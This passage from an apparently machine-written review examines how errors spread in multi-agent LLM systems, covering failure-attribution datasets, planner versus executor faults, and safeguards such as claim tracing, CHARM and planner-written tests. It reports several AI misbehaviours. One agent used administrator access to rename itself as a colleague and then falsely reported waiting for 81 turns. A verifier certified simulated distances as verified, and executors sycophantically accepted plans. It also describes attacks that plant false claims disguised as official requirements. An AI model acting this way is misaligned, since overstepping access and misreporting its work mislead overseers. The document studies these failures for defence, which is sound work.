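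Banu works out how large a ratio of failure probabilities could be under the assumptions of the serial model. If each of $n$ agents makes an error with probability $p$, the team fails with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$. Dividing by the single agent's failure probability $p$ gives

$$A_{\text{independent}} = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p} \le n.$$

Now add a central reviewer that catches each error with probability $d$. An error reaches the result with probability $p(1-d)$, so

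$$A_{\text{centralised}} = \frac{1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n}{p} \le n(1-d).$$

With three agents and a 10% error rate, amplification is 2.71 without a reviewer. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers it to 1.43.

The independent teams in the main experiments had three agents, so this model limits their amplification to 3 and cannot produce the reported 17.2. It can explain a ratio between two architectures, because $A_{\text{independent}}$ divided by $A_{\text{centralised}}$ approaches $1/(1-d)$ when errors are rare. The reported ratio is 17.2 to 4.4, or about 3.9, which would correspond to an orchestrator that catches 74% of errors. But Banu warns against reading the factors as estimates of $n$ or $d$, and treats them only as consistent with the idea that a central check suppresses errors.

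The assumption that agents err independently fails when workers follow a false plan. If the workers always follow the plan and make no mistakes of their own, the team fails exactly as often as a single agent that is as likely as the planner to get the refund period wrong. The ratio of their failure probabilities is then 1 whether the error leads to two wrong payments or 200, so it doesn't measure how the damage from one error grows.

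The reviewer's detection rate does not apply to a false plan either. In Banu's model, the central agent finds errors by comparing the workers' outputs with each other and with the task description. Neither comparison exposes a false limit that all the workers took from the plan, so $d$ could be close to zero for the planner's own error even if the same orchestrator catches most of its workers' mistakes.

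Kim and colleagues varied the orchestrator's strength on the web-browsing tasks but did not plant errors in it. In each of three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers: 21% against 19% for GPT, 42% against 37% for Claude and 23% against 18% for Gemini. With 100 tasks, gaps of two to five points could be due to chance. In *PEAR*, by contrast, a weak planner usually did more harm than a weak executor. The two setups also differed in that Kim and colleagues gave the workers tools and several rounds to investigate, while *PEAR* told its executor to follow the plan exactly.

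### Comparisons at equal compute

A team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, and extra calls can improve answers even without cooperation between agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving every design the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several linked facts. The table shows accuracy at two of the budgets, averaged over all eight combinations of model and question set.

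| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Planner, then workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Planner, then workers in parallel | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Two debaters | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Several independent workers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

With only 100 tokens, no design could do much reasoning. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. Its gap over the better teams was small at 500 tokens, so the main result is that a planner and workers brought no benefit to justify the extra handoffs. These are averages, and results varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66% of one question set with sequential workers and 60% alone. Tran and Kiela caution that Gemini's budget setting is unreliable,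 and that several calls can produce more visible thinking than one call with the same nominal budget.

They explain the result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ a message produced from $C$. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reasoning is simple: an agent that has $C$ could write the message itself and then make whatever decision its reader would have made. A handoff can therefore lose information about the answer but cannot create any.

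The theorem describes the best possible use of $C$, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly. The theorem also assumes that the message contains nothing from outside $C$. A retriever that opens the refund policy brings in a fact missing from the planner's context. A single agent could open the policy too, so the advantage comes from looking it up, not from having a separate retriever.

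Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies that compare multi-agent teams with single agents. Many compared a team with one answer from one model. When teams were instead compared with several answers from one model, combined by a vote or similar rule, 53 of 123 apparent gains disappeared. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than baselines of this kind or baselines with a matched budget. They were less accurate on average in all eight studies with such baselines, while teams did better in the one study with a different type of baseline.

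Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results from Choi and colleagues in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote over the five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself lowered accuracy.

That vote also cost less than the debate. If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds and read each other's previous answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

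$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. For five agents, two rounds and prompts as long as the answers, $k$ is 20. An equal-cost comparison would therefore let one model answer 20 times before voting.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can add information about the answer only if some agents hold relevant evidence that the others lack. Even then, one agent has to pass the evidence on and another has to use it. In an experiment that split the evidence among debating agents, their accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and below that of a control with mismatched content.

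## Records of failed runs and reports from systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which error to plant or which agent to weaken. Records of failed runs show which errors arise when nobody plants one. Researchers go through the traces (full records) of runs that ended with a wrong answer or no answer, and mark where they think each run went wrong.

### How researchers annotate a failed run

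In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. The systems were answering questions from GAIA, the benchmark also used in the test of misleading agent descriptions, and from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. Fifty-eight of the runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system whose orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, in which a manager agent assembles a new team of experts for each question.

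Three experts annotated the runs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step for each. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns the failure into a success}\}.$$

An annotator who only reads the log has to imagine the corrected run, so the label is a judgment and not a measurement.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified symptoms instead. Human experts studied traces from several frameworks and derived a taxonomy called MAST, with 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. A language model then applied the same labels to more traces, bringing the collection to 1,642. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of weak verification.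 In a chain of agents estimating a probability, the later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

The same symptom can come from different faults, and a reviewer may need different information to catch each one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found the MAST symptom "incorrect verification" in 44 failed runs. The underlying fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handoff in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective task description in 2. A reviewer would have needed the source of the claim in some of these runs and the user's original request in others.

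Annotators also follow different rules about whom to blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a collection of 220 failed runs called TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest one after which failure is inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

TraceElephant attributes a failure to a later agent if that agent was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. Suppose the refund shop adds a reviewer to compare the plan with the policy before any payment, and the reviewer approves the 90-day limit without checking it. The Who&When rule attributes the failure to the planner, because a correct limit would have saved the run. The TraceElephant rule attributes it to the reviewer, because the run could still have succeeded until the reviewer approved the limit.

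Experts who follow the same rule still disagree. In TraceElephant's first round, the annotators' agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion.

A small sample is enough to find the common kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 11 broader ones. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 broader types but only 81% of the detailed ones, and even samples of 500 missed some. The rarest types included misread tool outputs and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement. Sycophancy may be labeled rarely partly because an executor that accepts an incorrect plan looks the same in a log as one that follows a correct plan.

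### Ninety-five runs and where their faults began

Wang and colleagues studied 88 runs from Who&When and 7 from the human-labelled part of the MAST collection. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which may come before the step labelled decisive in Who&When. They also recorded how the fault spread, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

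Claude, a language model, annotated the traces. A separate instance read each trace from start to finish and filled in 38 fields, citing a step or line for every event. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 runs, medium for 55 and low for 2, but Wang and colleagues have no figures on how well people would agree with the results. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested several models as judges of failed runs and found that they could disagree about why the same run had failed, which is a reason for caution.

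| Kind of first fault | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or input | 25 | 26% |
| Observation misread or dropped | 10 | 11% |
| Faulty handoff or coordination | 8 | 8% |
| Faulty connection to a tool | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

Invented material, the kind of error in the first version of the refund run, comes second. It included lookups that an agent never performed and placeholder inputs, such as a dummy password for a map service, that an agent passed to a tool as real ones. In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the information the agents were working from, such as a plan, a list of facts or a description of a web page's contents.

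In the Who&When runs, the first fault came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. The longest gap was 126 steps. An invented fact typically surfaced within 5 steps and a misread observation after 8.5, though only ten runs had a misread observation as the first fault. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents that also found that errors occurred early and became visible late.

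The model's annotations can be partly checked against the human labels. In 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, the model chose the same step as the experts. In 37 it chose an earlier one, usually because the plan or the list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the experts' step merely acted on it, as in the refund run. Both annotations can be right in such cases, because the earliest fault may not be the decisive one. An early mistake can remain harmless for many steps while the agents still have time to correct it.

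In the remaining 11 runs, the experts had chosen an earlier step than the model. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that in most of them the experts had marked a real error that the agents later repaired. A different, uncorrected error then caused the failure.

The records also help to separate persistence, amplification and accumulation:

- The agents kept and reused the faulty information in 74 runs (78%), which is persistence.
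- One error influenced several later events in 23 runs (24%), which is closest to amplification.
- A second, independent fault contributed to the failure in 34 runs (36%), which is accumulation. In 8 of these, the second fault lay in the software that ran the agents.

The same run can appear in more than one of these counts. Persistence was much more common than amplification, but the annotators counted influence on later events, not the size of the damage, so a wrong belief that caused 200 payments in one step might not have counted as amplification.

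### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. The table shows what happened to the evidence.

| What agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| Mentioned it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
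| Acted on it, but the run still failed | 7 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the 68 runs. The protocol also had a category for evidence that no agent saw, which presumably covers the one run missing from the table. In one of the 19 runs, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The refund run belongs with the other 27 runs, in which nothing in the trace contradicted the error. To catch the error, the agents in those runs would have had to fetch new information, while the agents in the other 68 only needed to use what they had. The experiments on accepted premises gave several reasons why a model might not use information it already has, such as deference to other agents, but the log of a failed run rarely shows which reason applied.

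Agents, tools or verifiers flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The flag came from the agent that made the error or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in 3. In 14 more runs, an agent only expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody followed up.

Agents responded in some way in 34 runs, sometimes even though nobody had clearly flagged a problem. Four of these responses removed part of the faulty information, and none removed all of it. Most often, an agent changed its next action but kept the assumption behind the previous one. For example, a planner working from a mistaken 90-day limit might respond to a failed search by changing the search terms, then make the same mistake with the new results.

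#### Why failed runs exaggerate these numbers

Wang and colleagues read only failed runs. If the executor in the refund run had noticed a conflicting date and corrected the plan, the run would have succeeded and would not be in the sample.

Counting only failed runs could make the 88% figure much higher than the rate across all runs. Suppose 1,000 runs contain evidence against an error. Agents ignore it in 88 runs, all of which fail. They act on it in the other 912, of which 12 fail for some other reason. Agents then ignored the evidence in 88% of the 100 failures, but in less than 9% of all runs. The 88% figure is equally consistent with agents that nearly always ignore evidence.

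The finding that no response removed the fault is weaker still, because the method almost guarantees it. The annotator had to record a fault that contributed to the failure. If a response had completely removed a fault, the annotator would usually have had to record a different one, as happened in the 11 runs where the agents repaired the error the experts had marked.

Records of failed runs alone cannot show whether later agents usually reduce a planner's error or pass it on. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 380 runs for TraceElephant but kept only the 220 failures, leaving out the 160 successes. Annotating both groups with the same protocol would help answer the question by showing how often agents met contrary evidence and used it.

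#### Returning to an earlier state

Some agent software saves checkpoints so that a run can return to an earlier state after an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. In the other 4, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. They also judged that a separate model that read the unused evidence could have exposed the error in 74% of the runs. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments.

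A checkpoint would help little in the refund run. If the shop restored the executor to the moment before the payments, the executor would still have a plan with a 90-day limit. Restoring the planner would remove that limit, but the planner could write it again because it still would not have opened the policy. A checkpoint also does not undo payments, and Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat a payment that has already gone through.

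### Two systems that failed in different ways

Magentic-One and CaptainAgent supplied nearly all of the 95 runs, and their failures had little in common.

| | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs annotated | 29 | 59 |
| First fault was an invention | 7% | 39% |
| Fault entered when the system took on the task | 0% | 20% |
| Trace contained contrary evidence | 90% | 64% |
| Someone or something flagged a deviation | 41% | 25% |
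| Median steps from fault to visible failure | 18 | 5 |
| Ended with an answer that no agent wrote | 55% | 0% |

Run length explains part of the contrast. The median Magentic-One run in the sample had 33 steps and the median CaptainAgent run had 9, so contrary evidence had more chances to appear in a Magentic-One run. Magentic-One's orchestrator also uses a progress record to detect loops, which accounts for the higher rate of flagged deviations. The new plans were often still based on the mistaken belief, so the loop returned in another form.

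CaptainAgent's failures include the closest natural counterpart to the refund run. Wang and colleagues attribute the 20% of faults that occurred at the start to managers that gave the team the wrong task. In their more detailed count, the manager passed on a garbled or substituted task description in 10 of the 59 runs (17%). The experts in those runs never received the user's real question, so they could reason correctly and still answer the wrong one. A verifier could then confirm that the answer fitted the manager's description of the task.

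These 10 runs show that a false premise from the agent in charge can make a team fail even when no attacker or experimenter planted it. The 17% is a share of failures in one system, so it does not measure how often such managers garble a task. CaptainAgent's manager writes a new task description for each team, which gives it an extra chance to get the task wrong. In a fixed workflow, a program can instead pass the user's original words to every role.

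#### Answers that no agent wrote

The last row of the table comes from a fault that Wang and colleagues found by accident. In many Magentic-One runs, the orchestrator crashed after the model provider's content filter rejected one of its requests. The experiment script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A text search of all 184 Who&When logs found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs and in none of the CaptainAgent runs. This result does not depend on the language model's annotations.

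In 25 of the 26 runs, the script printed such an answer. Who&When's experts had blamed the orchestrator in 4 of these and another agent in 21, most often the web agent. Those labels may still be right, because an agent may have ruined the run before the crash. But a developer who trusted them might work on the web agent and leave the cause of the crash unfixed.

### How often the planner is the source

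TraceElephant gives the most direct estimate of the planner's share of failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 85 failures from CaptainAgent and 91 from Magentic-One, both run on the two question sets used in Who&When, and 44 from SWE-agent, run on software faults. Planners and orchestrators were responsible for 18% to 29% of the failures, depending on the system. Agents that act on the outside world, by browsing the web or editing code, were responsible for about half.

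Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents dealing with the outside world fail more because websites, files and other programs are unpredictable. The planners mostly made mistakes in dividing the task, choosing agents and coordinating them. The decisive steps were concentrated near the start in Magentic-One and SWE-agent, when the system makes its first plans and assigns the work, but were spread across the run in CaptainAgent.

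Under the TraceElephant rule, blame for a planner's mistake moves to any later agent whose job was to catch it, which lowers the planner's share. An orchestrator also takes the blame for a worker's error it should have caught, which raises that share. The 18% to 29% range therefore isn't the share of failures that began with a false plan. SWE-agent's 44 failures also involve no handoff between agents, because it is a single agent whose planning and editing count as separate components.

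An agent's share of the failures also depends on how many steps it takes. Suppose a planner takes 5 of the 50 steps in each run and causes 25% of the failures. Each of its steps is then three times as likely to cause a failure as a step by another agent. An agent that browses the web for most of the run has many more chances to fail, so a larger share of the failures doesn't necessarily mean it is the weaker agent.

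The 95-run study used a different rule and got similar figures. The first fault entered while an agent was deliberating or dividing up the task in 24 runs (25%), and while an agent was carrying out a step in 34 (36%). These categories are phases of work rather than roles, so the 24 runs may include faults by executors, which also deliberate when they choose their next search. Adding the 10 runs with garbled task descriptions to the 24 raises that share from 25% to 36%.

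By all these figures, most failures in these systems do not start with the planner. This is consistent with the finding in *PEAR* that a weak planner does more harm than a weak executor, because an agent that causes few failures can still cause serious ones.

### Telling a planner's fault from an executor's

An executor's wrong action may come from its own mistake or from a faulty instruction. In one Who&When run, the user wanted a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator noted the constraints at step 14, the web agent overlooked them at step 16, and the violation became visible at step 19. The orchestrator may have failed to pass the limit on clearly, or the web agent may not have followed a clear instruction.

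Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, propose an automatic method called CHIEF for such cases. It works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks. For each agent, it records what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and it links every output to the later steps that used it.
2. The model writes down what a correct result for each subtask would look like. It then works backwards from the last subtask and marks the steps that deviate.
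3. For each marked step, the method looks for a cause further up the chain. If the agent had sound inputs and produced a wrong output, the fault is its own. If its inputs were already wrong, the search moves back to the step where sound information first became false.

Loops need a separate rule because a planner and an executor can fail together many times. CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps giving essentially the same command despite repeated error messages, and to the executor if the planner tries different approaches but the executor's results are still wrong. It also rules out any agent whose error the system later corrected.

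In the refund run, the third stage would trace the executor's payments back to the planner's 90-day limit only if the model had the correct limit. But nobody opened the policy, so the correct 30-day limit does not appear in the log. The model might well write "every order is under 90 days old" as its description of a correct result and find no fault. The loop rule would not help either, because the refund run produces no error messages. If the planner had copied the limit from a forged document, the search should continue past the planner to the step that fetched the forgery.

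A second approach is to replay part of the run. In TraceElephant, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, an attribution agent proposes up to three suspect steps. Their software then reruns the system up to each suspect step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and observes the next three steps. If the agent now behaves correctly, that supports the suspicion. The replay stops after three steps because many failures have several causes in the system's design, so even a correct repair may not make the run succeed. The method therefore tests whether a step was faulty but does not establish that it alone caused the failure.

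*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that other researchers train a small model on runs with planted faults or compare many repeated runs statistically. It notes that most of these methods rely on the trace and do not use information about which agents can communicate.

### How accurate automatic attribution is

Researchers test these methods by comparing their answers with the experts' labels. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the right agent and the share in which it identified the exact step.

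| Method | Test runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the original study (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, Magentic-One | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | Who&When, CaptainAgent | 76.8% | 52.0% |
| Attribution agent, outputs only | TraceElephant | 54% | 17% |
| Attribution agent, full traces | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Attribution agent, full traces and replay | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |

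CHIEF did better than the eight other methods in its comparison, but it chose the wrong step in about seven out of ten Magentic-One runs. Some of its apparent errors may be errors in the labels, since 21 of the 58 Magentic-One labels attribute the failure to another agent in a run where the orchestrator crashed.

Full traces make failures much easier to attribute. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. According to TraceElephant, at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be attributed reliably from outputs alone. If an executor pays the wrong customers, for example, investigators can tell whether it received the 90-day limit only if the log includes its input.

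These tests are easier than real debugging in one respect, because the methods were given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the attribution agent identified the right agent in 59.1% of the TraceElephant failures and the right step in 26.1%. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one might do better.

Planner errors are especially hard to find. When the decisive step fell in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the attribution agent located it in 8% of cases, compared with 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad division of the task or a false starting assumption may have no visible effect until much later, while a late error often leaves a visible conflict nearby. A company that used such a method to count the causes of its failures would probably undercount faulty plans and overcount failed actions.

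### From benchmark runs to systems in use

The failed runs in Who&When and TraceElephant come from real agent systems, but the tasks are test questions with known answers. No person took part in the 95 runs, and none of them changed a system outside the test environment. They therefore show how a false premise ends up in an answer, but not how it leads to an action outside the test, such as a bank transfer.

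Wang and colleagues describe a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. It was acting on a false premise about the state of the work, namely that it had asked Alex, even though two of its observations contained evidence that it had not. Restoring the agent's memory would not have reversed the name change.

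In a second simulation, agents ran a vending business. Every model tested had some runs that went off course after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. Neither simulation has the fixed roles of the refund workflow, but in both, an agent acted on a mistaken belief for a long time.

A study by Pan and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, examined 86 deployed systems in 26 fields and found that 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate their work. In Magentic-One, the median gap between the first fault and the visible failure was 18 steps. A person who checks after ten steps could therefore catch a false plan before it does much harm, or could approve it before anything looks wrong.

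The outcome depends on what the person checks. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues also cite, 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident in the result but missed silent defects because they ran general checks not designed to expose a particular fault. The manager in the refund run could make the same mistake by confirming only that all 300 payments had gone through.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of supervision. In another study, two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

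A company has to find its failed runs before it can study them. Benchmark researchers can identify failures because they have the right answers, which a company may not have. *MAESTRO* reports that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from 29,000 runs in which experimenters corrupted messages between agents, and 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign. The refund run would also look like a success in the shop's logs. It would enter a collection of failed runs only if someone later compared the payments with the policy, and by then the log might no longer include what the planner had read.

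## Tests of other safeguards

A workflow can avoid relying on an incomplete log by recording the source of each claim during the run. It can then also hold a claim back before another agent reads it. Other safeguards test each subtask against criteria that the planner writes, take a vote at every step, or return results to the planner so it can revise the plan. Several of these safeguards have no correct reference text to compare with, unlike the handoff checks and end checks in *The Hallucination Snowball*.

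### Tracing where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues, who planted the outdated notice in six frameworks, also built software that intercepts every message between agents. It handles a message in four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with the claims the software has already confirmed. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow otherwise.
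3. Depending on the mode, the software looks up none, some or all of the yellow claims in a knowledge base, which can turn them green or red.
4. If any claim is red, the software returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. If none is red, it passes the message on and labels the remaining yellow claims as uncertain.

After a set number of failed rewrites, the software drops the red claims and sends the rest, so that the workflow doesn't stall.

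Xie and colleagues tested the software on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. As in their earlier attacks, they sent a false claim either as a plain message or disguised as an official requirement or an urgent security warning. The table shows how often the final result was free of the claim and how much each usable result cost.

| Safeguard | Yellow claims looked up | Free of the claim, all messages | Free of the claim, disguised messages | Tokens | Seconds |
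|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks its own message | Not applicable | 32% | 6% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Tracing, Speed mode | None | 89% | 86% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Tracing, Balanced mode | Those from influential agents | 93% | 90% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Tracing, Strict mode | All | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The disguised messages are the better test, because the frameworks mostly resisted plain messages even without a safeguard. Disguised claims affected about 98% of final results in these three frameworks with no safeguard, and between 7% and 14% with tracing. Most of this benefit came from the Speed mode, which only compares claims with each other and labels the uncertain ones, without looking anything up.

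A run with no safeguard used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. The Speed mode used about three times as many tokens and took more than three times as long, and the Strict mode used nearly eight times as many tokens. These ratios are approximate because the no-safeguard figures include all runs, while the figures for the two modes include only runs with a usable result.

Protection was weakest in LangGraph. In the Speed mode, only 58% of its results were free of a claim disguised as an official requirement. Looking up every uncertain claim raised this to 85%, but did not help with the security warnings, for which the figure was 77% in all three modes.

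Detecting a false claim did little good unless the software also stopped it. When Xie and colleagues switched off blocking and rewriting, only 3% of results were free of the claim, although each run still used about 35,000 tokens. Blocking too much can make results unusable. AGrail, which replaces a whole suspicious message with a placeholder, kept the claim out of 79% of results, but only 11% of its runs produced something usable. The tracing software removes single claims and keeps the rest of the message, and 88% of its runs in Speed mode were both usable and free of the claim.

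In LangGraph, the Speed mode cut the share of agents holding the claim at the end from 80% to 18%. When the propagation model was fitted to these runs, the transmission rate $\beta$ fell from 0.42 to 0.07, but the recovery rate $\delta$ was zero, so $\beta\rho(A)$ was still greater than $\delta$. According to the model, the software slows the claim enough to limit its spread in a short run but would not stop it from spreading in a long one.

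In the refund run, the planner's 90-day claim would be yellow, because it is the first statement about the refund period and no confirmed information supports or contradicts it. In Speed mode, the executor would receive the claim labeled as uncertain. An executor told to follow the plan, with no access to the policy, might pay anyway. Balanced mode would look the claim up, because a planner is an influential agent. If the knowledge base held the real policy, the planner would get its message back with the 30-day rule before the retriever started.

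If the policy in the knowledge base were forged, the software would instead confirm the 90-day limit. If a later agent correctly wrote "30 days", the software would mark that claim red and send it back. Wrong confirmations are therefore harmful, so the choice of model for the comparisons matters. In a small hand-labelled test, the model that Xie and colleagues used marked 2.3% of unsupported claims green, while GPT-4o-mini marked 20.5%.

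### Watching for changes between stages

CHARM, which Mishra (2026) presents in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, does not keep a record of individual claims. It monitors a pipeline that searches for documents and reasons over them in five stages, and it gives every stage three scores between 0 and 1. The support score rises when the retrieved documents don't back up the stage's output. The meaning score rises when the content drifts away from earlier stages, and the confidence score rises when the model becomes more certain than its earlier confidence would predict. CHARM halts the pipeline if

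$$0.4\,a_{\text{support}} + 0.4\,a_{\text{meaning}} + 0.2\,a_{\text{confidence}} \ge 0.55.$$

It then retrieves new documents, asks a second model to verify the claim, or returns to an earlier stage. Mishra also proposes sending the most serious cases to a person, but did not test this.

In 1,500 runs with planted errors, CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors within one stage of where they entered. RAGAS, which checks only the retrieval stage, caught 41.7%. CHARM and its repairs reduced the number of wrong final answers by 82.1%. The monitoring added about 0.2 seconds per stage and needed no extra calls to a large model. Among the repairs, verification by a second model doubled the computation, and returning to an earlier stage multiplied it by 1.8.

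CHARM also raised a false alarm in 5.3% of clean runs. The number of clean runs is unclear, because the paper gives a total of 500 but lists 600. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary runs contained an error of this kind, CHARM would catch about 45 of them and halt about 50 clean runs, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

Natural errors were harder to detect than planted ones. Mishra tested CHARM on 50 runs that had failed without any planted error, and it flagged 38 (76%) before the final answer. In the tests with planted errors, it had flagged all of them by that point. The 12 runs it missed contained errors that appeared only in the last stage.

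None of the planted errors were in a plan, and CHARM would probably miss the planning error in the refund run. Even if the support score reached its maximum of 1 because no document backed the 90-day limit, it would add only 0.4 to the total. The meaning would not drift, because every role follows the plan. The total would therefore stay below 0.55 unless the confidence score reached 0.75.

### Tests that the planner writes

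*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which the planner writes tests for each subtask along with the plan. Some tests are short Python programs, and others are written criteria that a language model applies. The executor sees only its own subtask and the earlier results it needs, not the user's request. If its output fails any test, it tries again with the error message, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner receives a record of the failure and writes a new plan.

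The experiment used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the executor. The table compares VERIMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with a planner whose subtasks go to a general-purpose checker. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that the paper reports wrong approvals as a share of all tasks, as its totals suggest.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | Planner with general checks | Planner with its own tests | Share of VERIMAP's wrong answers that passed its tests |
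|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68% | 78% | 78% | 97% |
| Short programs | 90% | 89% | 94% | 35% |
| Harder programs | 36% | 28% | 41% | 39% |
| School mathematics | 92% | 87% | 94% | 100% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 41% | 29% | 41% | 94% |

VERIMAP did at least as well as the alternatives on every set and cost roughly a tenth of a cent more per task. Its lead over GPT-4.1 alone was about 10 percentage points on the news questions but no more than about 4 points on the other sets. On the harder programs, the lead was 3 tasks out of 74. VERIMAP's advantage over general checks depended on the planner. On the news questions, general checks did better by 10 percentage points with o3 as the planner and by 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.

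The tests caught most of the wrong programs, because running a program can expose a fault that nobody had predicted. They caught almost none of the wrong answers to questions about mathematics or the news. A planner that doesn't know the answer can test whether the result is a number but often can't test whether it is the right one. The tests also rejected correct work in about a fifth of the programming tasks.

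#### Whether the tests repeat the planner's mistake

Planner-written tests work best when the planner is right about something that the executor gets wrong. One Olympiad problem asked for a value of $x$ that does not solve an equation for any value of another unknown, $a$. The executor answered 2 and −2, although −2 solves the equation for every $a$. The planner had passed the equation to the next subtask and written a program to test the result against it. −2 failed the test, and the executor corrected its answer.

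In the refund run, the error comes from the planner. Suppose it writes this test for the retriever: "Every order is under 90 days old, and no open request from the last 90 days is missing." The 300 orders pass. For the executor, it writes: "Every order on the list has been refunded once." The 300 payments pass too. These tests would catch a missing order or a double payment, but both depend on the false 90-day limit.

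The tests could even undo a correction. Suppose the retriever reads the policy and returns only the 100 orders that qualify. This output fails the first test because 200 requests are missing. The retriever then gets an error message and another attempt, and the easiest way to pass is to return all 300.

A test that checks whether the refund period in the policy is 90 days would expose the mistake, because running it requires opening the policy. The planner would write such a test only if it treated its own figure as something to check. A designer could require one for every limit in a plan, but Xu and colleagues did not test this proposal, and it would not work if the policy itself were forged.

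Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker planner may write worse tests and that badly specified tests could reinforce flawed reasoning. They never gave the planner a false belief, so their experiment cannot show how often such a belief would end up in the tests. The closest evidence comes from *Signed but Not Safe*, where the checking program approved harmful decisions after a hostile line corrupted the orchestrator's list of requirements.

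### Voting at every step

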